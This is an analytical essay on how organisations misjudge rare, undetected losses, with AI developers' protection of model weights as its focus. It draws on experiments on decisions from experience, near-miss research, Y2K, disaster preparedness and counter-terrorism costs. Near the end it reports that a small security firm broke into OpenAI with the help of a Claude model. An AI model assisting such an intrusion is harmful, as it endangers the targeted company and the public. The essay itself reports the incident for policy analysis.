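| Win 3 for sure, or an 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Win 3 for sure, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Lose 3 for sure, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 for sure, or an 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |

The third row is the most like a security decision. Losing 3 points for sure is like paying for protection, and the gamble is like going without. The gamble is slightly worse, losing 3.2 points on average, yet twice as many people took it when they had learned about it from experience.

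One reason is that people stop sampling early. Participants typically pressed each button about seven times. If each press has a one-in-ten chance of a loss, 48 per cent of people who press seven times will never see one. In the third problem, 12 of the 25 participants saw the big loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with only six of the other 13.

People may also pay more attention to what they saw last, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few. Hertwig and colleagues could predict 75 per cent of choices from the second half of a participant's draws but only 59 per cent from the first half. Later studies disagree. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, count ten studies that found such an effect, nine that found none and two that found the opposite.

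A 2018 review by Wulff and colleagues combines 80 data sets covering 4,400 people and more than 45,000 decisions from experience. It confirms the difference between the two kinds of decision but finds it smaller, at 10 to 13 percentage points depending on the measure. In 36 per cent of trials where people could stop drawing whenever they liked, at least one possible outcome never came up. Wulff and colleagues consider small samples the biggest cause of the difference.

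Small samples may not be the only cause. Several research teams tried to remove sampling error, for example by making everyone draw 100 times, and still found an average difference of about 15 points. The results ranged from 3.5 to 26 points, and some of the methods changed the task in other ways. Wulff and colleagues also looked at trials in which people happened to see outcomes at close to their true odds, and the difference persisted in five of the six problems they could check. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also argue that sampling error isn't the whole explanation. So people often neglect a rare loss because they have never seen it, but they may also give too little weight to one they have seen.

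Knowing the odds gives only partial protection. In *Feedback Produces Divergence from Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice* (Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer, 2008), people knew the odds of each gamble but also saw results as they went along, and seeing the results moved their choices away from the usual exaggerated concern about small probabilities. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 for sure and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to start with the sure loss but come to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. A company could therefore begin with a sound threat assessment and gradually stop acting on it, even if nobody revises the assessment.

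One of the review's findings makes the effect less certain for AI developers. The difference was about 20 points when people chose between a safe option and a risky one, but it nearly disappeared on one of the two measures when both options were risky. A developer never has a safe option, because even very good security leaves some chance of theft. Still, two research projects supplied more than half of the choices between risky options, so this result is less well supported than the number of trials suggests.

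### Lucky escapes

Suppose an intruder gets within one step of a model's weights, then mistypes a command and sets off an alarm. The company could conclude that its monitoring works, or that it was lucky the intruder made a typing error. Psychologists call such an event a near miss, and their experiments suggest that people often draw the more reassuring conclusion.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate the project manager in a story about a mission. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and avoided failure only by luck in the third. The lucky manager got similar ratings to the successful one, and both were rated significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people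 who didn't.

This may be rational, since a system that has survived several close calls may be sturdier than it looked, which could justify a slightly lower estimate of the danger. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but found that people felt safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability of failure. A security chief could therefore report the same risk figure every year while the board worried less and less.

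Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. Both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss in the studies behind *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people see it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people take more risks if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer if they see it as one that almost happened. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable", and explains that signs of harm make people more likely to see a near miss as vulnerable. Schneier (2015) brought the 2012 finding to the attention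 of security professionals in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a later experiment that tested this with an approaching hurricane. Some participants received no information about earlier storms, while others learned of a near miss, either with or without obvious damage. Those who learned of a near miss without obvious damage were the least likely to protect themselves. Their appetite for risk was the same as everyone else's, but they felt more optimistic. An intruder who copies files and leaves the originals intact causes no visible damage, so even a break-in that the company discovers may leave people more optimistic.

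Managers can also influence how people interpret near misses. Design World describes a study by Madsen and colleagues of problems on NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA was better at recognising near misses, instead of passing them off as successes, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects. This evidence comes from a real organisation, but NASA's leaders may have changed other things at the same time as their message, and those changes could also explain the improvement.

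Most near-miss experiments use imaginary situations, and evidence from real storms is less clear. Dow and Cutter studied people in South Carolina who had evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. According to Dillon, the needless evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Their behaviour is also mild evidence against the preparedness paradox, because their earlier precaution had turned out to be unnecessary.

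### Running a simulated company

Security managers might learn better than students pressing buttons for a few cents. Jalali, Siegel and Madnick (2018) tested this with a computer game in *Decision-making and biases in cybersecurity capability development*. They recruited 29 master's students with no experience and, at a security conference, 38 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience.

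Each player ran a company for five simulated years. Once a year, the player could spend up to 5 per cent of the IT budget on each of prevention, detection and recovery. Every dollar spent on security reduced that year's profit, and the protection took time to build up. Players who waited for an attack before investing therefore looked better at first but did worse later. Every game included five attacks, which always came at the same times in the first version and had random timing and severity in the second.

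The professionals did not earn significantly more than the students in either version, but with only 67 players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021) reports a similar result from a tabletop security game that 948 people played in 208 sessions. The players included security experts, risk analysts and board members, and no group made significantly better decisions than the others.

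Jalali and colleagues also report that the professionals learned from practice, because those who played more rounds had higher best scores. This is weak evidence, since someone who plays more rounds will tend to have a higher best score through luck alone, particularly when the attacks are random. The correlation between rounds played and best score among the professionals was 0.35 in the first version and 0.32 in the second. It was about the same among the students, at 0.39 and 0.34, although Jalali and colleagues did not count those figures as significant.

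The game gives players far more feedback than an AI developer gets. Attacks always come, and the typical professional played the first version nine times in ten minutes, facing 45 attacks over 45 simulated years. Even a break-in that the simulated company doesn't detect reduces its profit. By the game's formula, profit falls by a fifth if attackers have compromised four of the company's 100 computer systems without being noticed. Players who neglected detection would therefore see the damage in their results, but an AI developer could have a record year even after a state had copied its model weights.

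The game is therefore a good test of whether people invest early when protection takes time to build, but not of whether they neglect thefts they can't see. Players were also promised an award for the highest profit. When attacks are random, such an award encourages people to gamble on facing few of them, which may have made the players look more careless than they would be at work.

Newer games are closer to the decisions a young technology company makes. *Threats & Trade-offs* (Stsiampkouskaya, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) presents a game in which players run a start-up and must divide limited resources between security and innovation. *Balancing Risk and Reward in Cybersecurity Investment Decisions* (Kim, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) uses another game to identify five areas in which poor decisions often contribute to harmful incidents.

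In a laboratory game by Cartwright and Xue, people could spend money on preventing a cyberattack or on recovering from one, and many chose recovery. This can be sensible when a company can restore its files from good backups. But a developer can't get its weights back from a thief, so a manager who favoured recovery over prevention in weight security would be preparing for a recovery that isn't possible.

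### What people spend after a breach

If companies learn mainly from losses they notice, they should spend more after a costly attack. In a national survey of 2,228 Americans, people who had suffered a ransomware attack intended to invest more in security than similar people who hadn't. The difference was nearly half a standard deviation, which is substantial for a survey of this kind. But people who had experienced a data breach hardly differed from those who hadn't, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

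The respondents knew about both kinds of attack, so undetected theft can't explain the contrast. A more likely explanation is that ransomware costs the victim money, while much of the harm from a data breach falls on other people. The survey asked individuals what they intended to do and did not track what companies spent. But if companies behave the same way, better detection would correct only part of the problem. A developer that discovered a theft of its weights might not add much security, because part of the harm would fall on the public.

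Jalali and colleagues cite 2014 research by Kwon and Johnson which found that investing in security before trouble occurs is more cost-effective than reacting afterwards and leads to fewer failures. Companies that invest early may also be better run in other ways, so early spending may not fully explain the difference.

Insurance shows more directly how attention to a danger can rise and fall. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, sales of new flood policies across the United States rose by 53 per cent in a year. By 2008 sales were back to their earlier level, and a third of existing policyholders had cancelled. The risk of flooding in most of the country was probably much the same in 2008 as in 2006, when people were buying more, though some of the new customers may have been buying insurance they should have had all along.

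Researchers can hold the risk constant in an experiment. Kunreuther and Pauly (2015), in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, told people the chance of a hurricane and the damage it would do, and that neither would change between periods. Participants decided in each period whether to buy insurance. Wharton's *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2023), which covers experiments with 1,346 people in Florida and 1,041 Dutch homeowners, reports that 31 per cent of the American participants switched between insured and uninsured at least once. With fixed odds, they had little reason to change their minds. The other 69 per cent never switched, so many people either stuck to a plan or ignored what happened.

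### When people protect themselves too much

Some experiments find the opposite bias. In the most recent large one, *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour*, 4,800 people in four countries could buy insurance and security against online attacks. Many bought more of both than was worth the money. Those who bought insurance kept up or improved their security.

A near miss can also make people more careful. In *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (Rosoff, Cui and John, 2013), participants who were reminded of an earlier close call with a cyberattack were more likely to choose the safer response when the options were described in terms of what people could gain. People may respond differently to hurricanes and cyberattacks, or the reminder may have made participants think of a disaster that almost happened.

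The first experiments suggest that people who learn about a danger from a description will overprotect against it. In the study by Hertwig and colleagues, 64 per cent of the students who knew the odds accepted a certain loss of 3 points to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 32. That choice was correct by only 0.2 points on average, and other choices in the study suggest that people who know the odds give rare events too much weight. Security staff who read reports about state hackers may be in this position, while the executives who set their budget rely mainly on the company's own years without a known theft. The two groups could disagree about the same risk because they learned about it in different ways.

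A vivid loss can have the same effect as a frightening description. In small samples, a few unlucky people see a rare event far too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times with a one-in-ten chance of a loss, about 392 will see fewer than the expected two losses, and 323 will see more. The second group will tend to overprotect itself. This limits how much small samples can explain, because they make only somewhat more people too relaxed than too worried, and the average number of losses people see still matches the odds.

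### Losses that stay hidden

Undetected thefts don't balance out in this way, since they can only make losses look rarer. If players in the game with a one-in-ten chance of losing 32 points still suffered every loss but saw only a tenth of them, the chance of a loss would look like about one in a hundred.

| Number of draws | Sees no loss, all losses shown | Sees no loss, a tenth of losses shown |
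|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48% | 93% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | Almost nobody | 37% |

When players see every loss, almost all of them know about the danger after 100 draws. But if most losses are hidden, players will believe that the gamble loses 0.32 points on average, however many times they draw. They will therefore prefer it to a sure loss of 3 points, although its true average loss is 3.2.

None of these experiments reproduces that situation. Barron and Erev showed players the result of every choice. Hertwig and colleagues let players miss a rare loss while trying the buttons, but played out the final choice for real money. The near-miss studies told participants how the story ended, and Jalali and colleagues' game showed undetected break-ins as lost profit. This is partly a matter of definition. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski, 2023) defines the subject as choices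 that people make according to their preferences and adjust through repeated feedback, and an undetected theft provides no feedback.

Some researchers switch off feedback for part of an experiment, but participants then see neither gains nor losses, and they know feedback is missing. A developer sees the costs of security every day, and the outcomes it doesn't see are mainly losses. The laboratory effect sizes therefore can't serve as estimates for AI developers. The 20-point difference between described and experienced choices, for example, could be too low or too high.

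If managers treat a year without a known theft as a year without a theft, they would worry too little. They would be like players who keep pressing a button and seeing nothing happen, but without the occasional visible loss that makes such players more careful. If managers instead treat the year as missing information, they would have to rely on threat reports and expert advice, and would worry too much, as people who learn about rare events from descriptions tend to do. A company could encourage the first assumption by reporting "thefts this year: 0" on a slide instead of "thefts detected this year: 0", which at least leaves open the possibility that a theft went unnoticed.

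In most of these experiments, people also decide alone and within about an hour. A developer sets its security budget over months of argument between people with different jobs and different memories of past incidents. Dillon notes that researchers have not yet established what happens when some members of a group remember a near miss as proof of strength and others as a warning.

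## Does a quiet record make people cut security or keep adding to it?

Suppose an AI developer has gone five years without a known theft of its model weights. Its finance director concludes that nobody is trying to steal them and proposes a smaller security budget, while its security chief concludes that the defences are working and wants to keep them, and perhaps add more. The record is compatible with both views, and research on floods, computer bugs and terrorism suggests that either can prevail.

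### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a precaution unnecessary because the harm it prevented did not occur. If a health department contains an outbreak early, few people fall ill, and critics can cite the low number of cases as proof that the department overreacted. The mistake can also lead people to put more at risk. After years without a flood, people start to assume the land behind a levee is safe and build houses on it, so a later failure does more damage. A developer that trusts its quiet record could similarly keep increasingly valuable models behind the same defences.

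During the Covid-19 pandemic many people called this the "prevention paradox", but that name belongs to a different idea, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981. Rose pointed out that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. For example, if 1,000 people have a 10 per cent risk and 99,000 have a 1 per cent risk, the high-risk group will have about 100 cases and everyone else about 990. Rose's paradox matters for deciding whom a prevention programme should reach, but it doesn't involve anyone misreading a quiet record.

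The preparedness paradox applies only when the precaution worked. Sometimes the critics are right that there was little danger to begin with, and it can be very hard to tell the two cases apart.

### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read "00" as 1900. In the late 1990s companies and governments rushed to find and fix these programs before 1 January 2000, when many people feared that power, banking and air traffic systems would fail at the same time. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax, here comes a history lesson* puts the worldwide cost at around $300 billion, and *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) cites a figure as high as $500 billion. Very little went wrong that day.

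Quiggin, an Australian economist, argues that most of the money was wasted. His best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official committee on the bug first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, yet their computers kept working too. Few of America's 23 million small businesses reported failures, although surveys had found many of them unprepared. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35 per cent of all failures to come during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000. Quiggin knows of no critical system that failed that year, which was an early sign that the danger was small. He thinks most organisations should have waited and fixed problems as they appeared.

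The Conversation replies that software makers had sent out repairs worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves. Some American companies also helped their partners abroad. Motorola helped Asian suppliers find faults and paid for extra support staff for radio and paging networks in Italy, according to the Cult Education Institute's *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a repost of a news report from the time. Quiggin is unconvinced, because the case for the spending had been that experts needed to check vast numbers of devices one by one, which a shared repair could not do. He also asks why Australia couldn't have relied on other people's repairs if Italy could.

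Y2K tests found real faults. Thomas (2017) reports in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward to 31 December 1999 as an experiment. The security system locked everyone in or out, and the machines that recorded staff hours stopped working. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. Only 83 of them used dates, and about three of those (4 per cent) had a fault. Any one of these faults would have forced Kraft to stop a production line, because it can't sell food that may be undercooked. Some faults were not caught in time. In the Gulf Times, Thomas describes a medical screening program that began to give wrong results in January 2000, so women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests.

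Both men had taken sides before the date. Quiggin had written newspaper articles predicting that the bug would do little harm, and Thomas had led international work on fixing it at the consultancy Deloitte. Thomas admits that some suppliers used the scare to sell unnecessary upgrades, and Quiggin accepts that a few critical systems needed repair in advance.

Both may be largely right. Waiting for a failure is reasonable only if someone will notice the failure and can fix it. It was a good plan for a bus ticket machine that prints the wrong date, but not for a screening program that goes on producing normal-looking results. A theft of model weights may go unnoticed, and it may be impossible to undo.

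The Y2K dispute has lasted more than twenty years even though the evidence is unusually good. Everyone knew the date of the danger, most failures would have been obvious, and there were unprepared countries for comparison. Quiggin's strongest argument rests on that comparison, but a similar one would be almost useless for weight security, because developers with strong and weak defences could all report no thefts.

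### What voters reward

Even people who value a precaution may give nobody credit for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes in a county when it received more relief after disasters. A rise from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

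Yet preparedness seems to have been an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of it prevented $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle. They compared changes in counties' preparedness spending with later damage, and found that a 1 per cent increase in spending, or about $6.7 million nationally, went with a fall in damage of about $49.4 million. They put the total benefit of a dollar at about $15 when later years are included, allowing for interest and for defences wearing out.

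Given the margin of error in the underlying estimate, the saving within one cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average over everything the government paid for, so the next dollar would achieve less if officials chose the most urgent projects first, as Healy and Malhotra point out. Despite the estimated savings, Washington's spending on preparedness fell from 28 cents for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 one.

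Voters may reward disaster relief but not preparedness because they can't see how much damage a flood would have done without new drainage, which is an example of the preparedness paradox. But they may also just like receiving money, since relief consists mostly of direct payments, or they may never hear about the drainage. The data don't support the explanation that voters ignored preparedness only because the credit came after a president had left office. If that were the reason, they should have rewarded projects that began and finished within one term, and they didn't.

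Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters care about prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities supported more spending on it, even at the expense of relief or other programmes, and preferred candidates who pursued it. They also found that local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures, which matters because people will often say they support sensible policies. They suggest that voters seldom learn what a politician has done to prevent disasters, and cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes the same misjudgement.

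The two findings can both be true. Voters may want prevention and still fail to reward it because they don't know who provided it. A company's board could likewise want good security but hear about the security team only when a project is late, and so cut the team's budget without deciding that the threat wasn't real.

### When failure is quiet too

A flood defence can fail only in public, while weight security can fail without anyone noticing.

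| What happened | What people see at a levee | What an AI developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| No serious threat came | The river stayed low | Nothing |
| The defence worked | High water stopped at the wall | An alert, or nothing if the thief gave up quietly |
| The defence failed | Flooded streets | An alert, or nothing if the thief got away unnoticed |

People who live behind a levee can compare the height of the river with the height of the levee, so they have some idea how close they came to a flood. If they cut maintenance too far, they will eventually find out from a disastrous flood. A developer that cuts security too far may see no change in its record, because thefts can go undetected.

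The preparedness paradox covers only part of the problem, because it describes people who underrate a defence that worked. A developer that missed a theft could instead be praising a defence that failed. In that case, the finance director and the security chief would both be wrong, because there was a threat and the security didn't stop it.

The developer will usually have some visible successes, such as blocked logins and deleted malicious emails. These support the security chief's view of ordinary criminals but are little evidence about state attackers.

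### Why security rules pile up

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gives the best theoretical reason to expect too much security rather than too little. His 2016 paper, *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the fact that one break-in can prove a system insecure but no observation can prove it secure, because a break-in could still happen later.

Suppose a company requires long passwords. If a hacker gets in anyway, the company learns that long passwords aren't enough and adds another rule. To learn that long passwords aren't necessary, it would have to find a system with short passwords that nobody will ever break into. It can't observe the whole future, so no evidence could prove the rule unnecessary. Herley used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but a critic could still say that he had been lucky.

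A more modest claim, that a rule improves security without being essential, is almost as hard to refute. If people who follow the rule suffer as many break-ins as people who don't, a defender of the rule can still compare it to a lifeboat, which helps only if the ship sinks. The attack that the rule guards against may also be very rare. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would need to follow millions of users for several years to see whether the rule helps.

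Security rules can accumulate until they are impossible to follow. Herley calculates that a person with 100 accounts who follows the usual advice to give each a different, strong password must memorise 4,525 random bits, about as hard as learning the first 1,362 decimal places of pi. Nobody knows which rules to drop because nobody can show which matter least. In one survey, 231 security experts differed greatly on how important common advice was.

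Even a small rule can be hard to remove. Herley's slides, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), describe a 2009 dispute over whether websites should stop hiding passwords behind dots as people type them. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that they should, but after a week of furious argument online, he wrote that he had probably been wrong.

The argument is logically convincing, but organisations often drop a rule because it is a nuisance, without proof that they can do so safely. *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (Conversable Economist, 2014) reports that American airports had begun letting children under 13 and people over 74 keep their shoes on at security, and that a scheme for approved travellers spared as many as half of all passengers much of the usual screening. Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys in 2021 after the procedure contributed to an outage.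 It had no evidence that old keys were safe, and hackers later used one to read American officials' email.

Herley also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. Otherwise, he says, no claim about outcomes could be tested. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody notices, the company doesn't learn that its rules were insufficient, so the theft gives it no reason to add more. It would still have other reasons to, since Herley notes that even an imagined attack can justify a new rule, and a company can learn from attacks on others. But it would have to weigh those reasons against the burden of security, which it sees every day.

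Adding rules does not necessarily increase protection either. Herley reports that most users seem to ignore long, unranked lists of advice. His complaint about waste is strongest for measures that place a recurring burden on ordinary users. He accepts that a very valuable target may be unable to neglect any defence, and that waste matters less when most of the burden comes once, at the start. An isolated building for model weights might therefore be easier to justify than a daily approval step, although the building would also slow down the people who work in it.

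### How many attacks would justify the cost?

American spending on counter-terrorism is a well-known example of security that kept growing through quiet years. No attack on a similar scale followed those of 11 September 2001, yet *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) estimates that the extra cost of domestic security over the next decade exceeded a trillion dollars. This figure includes indirect costs such as the time passengers spend in airport queues.

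Mueller and Stewart don't try to estimate how many attacks this spending prevented. They work out how many it would have to face to be worth the money:

attacks per year = yearly cost / (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) applies this to a spending increase of $75 billion a year and assumes that the increase halved the risk.

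| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed without any counter-terrorism measures |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every four years |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 3 a century |

By comparison, they count 54 known cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States between 2001 and 2013, with 19 people killed. They conclude that the increase was probably too large. Some individual items are much easier to justify. The FBI's counter-terrorism budget of about $3 billion would pay for itself by stopping one attack like that of 11 September every 60 years, if it removed 90 per cent of the risk.

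In reply to the objection that there were few attacks because the spending worked, Mueller and Stewart argue that even if every known plot had succeeded, the damage would have been far below what the table requires. Police forces usually like to publicise their successes, and officials gave a Washington Post reporter no examples when she asked for them, so it is less likely that the police stopped bigger plots in secret. Deterrence is also a doubtful explanation, because a determined terrorist can easily find an unguarded target. There were also few plots in the first months after September 2001, before most of the new measures took effect.

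These replies are fairly strong for terrorism, mainly because terrorists want people to see their attacks. If clever terrorists had been carrying out successful attacks for a decade, Americans would know. The reasoning fails for the theft of model weights because a clever thief would want nobody to know.

The formula works for weights, but the answer can be very different when one loss is huge and the defence is cheap by comparison. The invented planner from the earlier example can buy a level of security for $23 million a year and would lose $10 billion in a theft. If that security halves the chance of theft, it breaks even when the chance would otherwise be 0.46 per cent a year, or about one theft in 217 years. Even a small risk is therefore enough to justify the spending, but no company could tell from its own record whether the true risk is above or below that level.

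### Who takes the blame

Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows on why security spending rarely falls. He argues that politicians who want more security can never be proved wrong, because they can say the measures worked if no attack comes and that the country needed even more if one does. Those who want less can never be proved right, and will be blamed for any future attack.

Quiggin found similar incentives in the year 2000 case. A manager who recommended waiting would have got little thanks for saving money, but could have been sued if a computer had failed. It was safer to recommend checking everything, because people would credit a quiet New Year to the checks. Quiggin thinks this helps explain why English-speaking countries, where people are more willing to sue, spent so much more than Italy.

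This evidence concerns politicians, officials and managers, but a company's security staff plausibly have the same incentives. Their job is to prevent break-ins, and other people lose the time that a new rule takes up. A security chief who removes a rule shortly before an intrusion will probably be blamed for it.

The risk of being blamed may be smaller than people think. Mueller and Stewart (2011) note that Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of them, and won re-election soon afterwards. Britain, Canada and Australia spend proportionately less than half as much as the United States on domestic security, apparently without political trouble. Mueller and Stewart chose these examples to support their case, so the examples show that restraint can be politically safe but not how often it is. And an official who wrongly expects to be blamed will be just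 as cautious as one who is right to expect it.

A more serious limit on fear of blame is that thefts can stay secret. Suppose removing a control raises the yearly chance of theft from 1 to 2 per cent, and the manager who removed it stays for three years. The decision has about a 3 per cent chance of leading to a theft in that time. If the company discovers every theft promptly, the manager has about a 3 per cent risk of being blamed. If it discovers only a tenth of them, the risk falls to about 0.3 per cent, while colleagues who no longer have to put up with the control are grateful immediately.

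So blame makes staff careful mainly about losses that will come to light. It could lead a company to spend heavily on stopping ransomware, which victims discover when the attacker demands payment, and to neglect spying. Inspections can partly make up for this, because an auditor can blame staff for breaking a rule even if no theft follows. But inspections only encourage staff to follow the rules the auditor checks, which may not be the ones that would stop a spy.

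### What decides the direction

Whether people add or cut security after years without a known incident seems to depend on four things that differ across the cases above: who bears the daily burden of a measure, who takes the blame for a loss, whether anyone would notice the loss, and who can remove the measure.

| Measure | Who pays day to day | Who takes the blame | Would a loss surface? | Who can drop it | Tendency |
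|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | Passengers and taxpayers | Officials | Yes, at once | Officials | More |
| Year 2000 repairs | The organisation | Managers who chose to wait | Usually | Managers | More, until the date passed |
| Disaster preparedness | Taxpayers | Politicians, mostly for poor relief | Yes | Politicians | Less |
| Replacing Microsoft's signing keys | Staff, and customers during an outage | Nobody until someone finds the theft | Only if someone notices the key in use | Microsoft | Less |

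Airport screening tends to grow because passengers bear much of the burden, while the officials who could relax it would be blamed for an attack. Microsoft's managers had nearly the opposite incentives, because customers noticed the outage at once, but the theft of a key may have gone undetected for about two years.

Visible losses are not enough to protect a prevention budget. Floods are obvious, yet preparedness still gets neglected in favour of relief. Officials at America's disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that after major disasters in the late 1980s and early 1990s, critics had focused on the failure to help victims. If a company's board likewise judges managers by how well they respond to a breach, the managers may get better at responding to breaches without getting much better at preventing them.

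A security control is most likely to be removed when the people who dislike it have the power to remove it. A control that a customer or regulator insists on can last through years of complaints. But the executives who set the rules may drop a control during a busy product launch if they depend on researchers who dislike it. Staff who can't remove a control may quietly ignore it, which leaves the company with as many controls as before but less protection.

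One company can therefore have too much security and too little at the same time. Password rules, training courses and warning messages pile up because they are little burden to the people who order them, and an ordinary break-in would embarrass those people. An isolated network for the model weights is expensive, and the theft it would prevent might never be discovered, so executives can put it off every year. A foreign intelligence service might then find the company easy to steal from, even though employees would find it strict.

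## Is biased learning why AI developers fall short on security?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Security reviews had placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminals, industrial spies and a developer's own staff. Biased learning could produce this shortfall if executives see no thefts, conclude that thefts are unlikely and put off expensive protection. But executives who understand the danger could end up at the same level, because security is expensive, much of the harm would fall on other people, and a company could lose its lead to a less careful competitor.

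### How far short they are

According to Faisal, the newspaper's information came from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, since outsiders can miss controls that a company keeps secret, though they can also miss weaknesses.

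Anthropic's risk report from August 2026 describes a similar position. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It did not design them to stop sophisticated insiders or states that attack through previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers. The report lists ten controls, such as a cap on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic withheld caveats about six of them from the public version, which doesn't identify the six.

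In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Breaking into part of a company is much easier than reaching its model weights, but SL3 is meant to stop whole teams of professionals, so a small firm's success is a bad sign.

The developers have been near this level for some time. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) guessed that most of them were between SL2 and SL3. If he was right, they have climbed less than one level in almost three years. They were working on security, though. Anthropic's security team, for example, had grown from two part-time members in 2022, one of whom was Ladish, to a few dozen by the time of his talk, with plans to double it.

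That growth contradicts the simplest version of biased learning, in which a company cuts security whenever it notices no theft. Anthropic had no publicly known theft in those years and still hired more security staff. But the whole company was also growing quickly, so the security team may not have grown as a share of all staff.

Attackers also improved with the help of AI, which may be why so much hiring produced so little movement on the scale. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects the problem to get even harder. Its models run on computers from more and more suppliers, some with weaker security than others, and AI is improving faster than defences. Thieves will also have more reason to steal the weights as developers close off easier ways to copy a model, such as distillation.

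### Five explanations

Each of the following explanations could account for weak security on its own, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What executives believe | What would make them add security |
|---|---|---|
| Biased learning | Theft is unlikely | Discovering a theft, or failing a realistic test |
| Harm to others | Theft is a real danger, but mostly to other people | Liability, regulation or publicity |
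| Competition | Strong security would be worth having if rivals had it too | Rivals doing the same, or a safe lead |
| Difficulty | Nobody can reach SL4 or SL5 yet | Research, time and government help |
| Low value | A thief would gain little from the weights | Models far better than anything people can download |

We can't tell from the security level alone which explanation is right. The invented planner from earlier sets security one level too low if the company detects a tenth of its thefts and assumes its record is complete. A planner who knows about every theft, but whose company bears only a tenth of the damage, makes the same choice. Both shares multiply the loss in the formula, so if both are a tenth, the company is two levels short and suffers 100 times as many thefts as it would under the best plan.

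Hidden thefts can also weaken security without misleading anyone. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay from early 2025, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that a hack the public never learns about could harm users and national security without costing the company anything. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $1 billion in lost business, but only if it became public, and one theft in ten does. An executive who knows this will still treat a theft as an expected loss of $100 million. Better evidence about past thefts won't change how much the developer spends on security if only the executive sees it.

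Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what AI companies say about danger and what they spend on security. She says they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). If she is right about the mismatch, the companies' incentives are a more likely cause than ignorance, and a legal requirement is a natural remedy.

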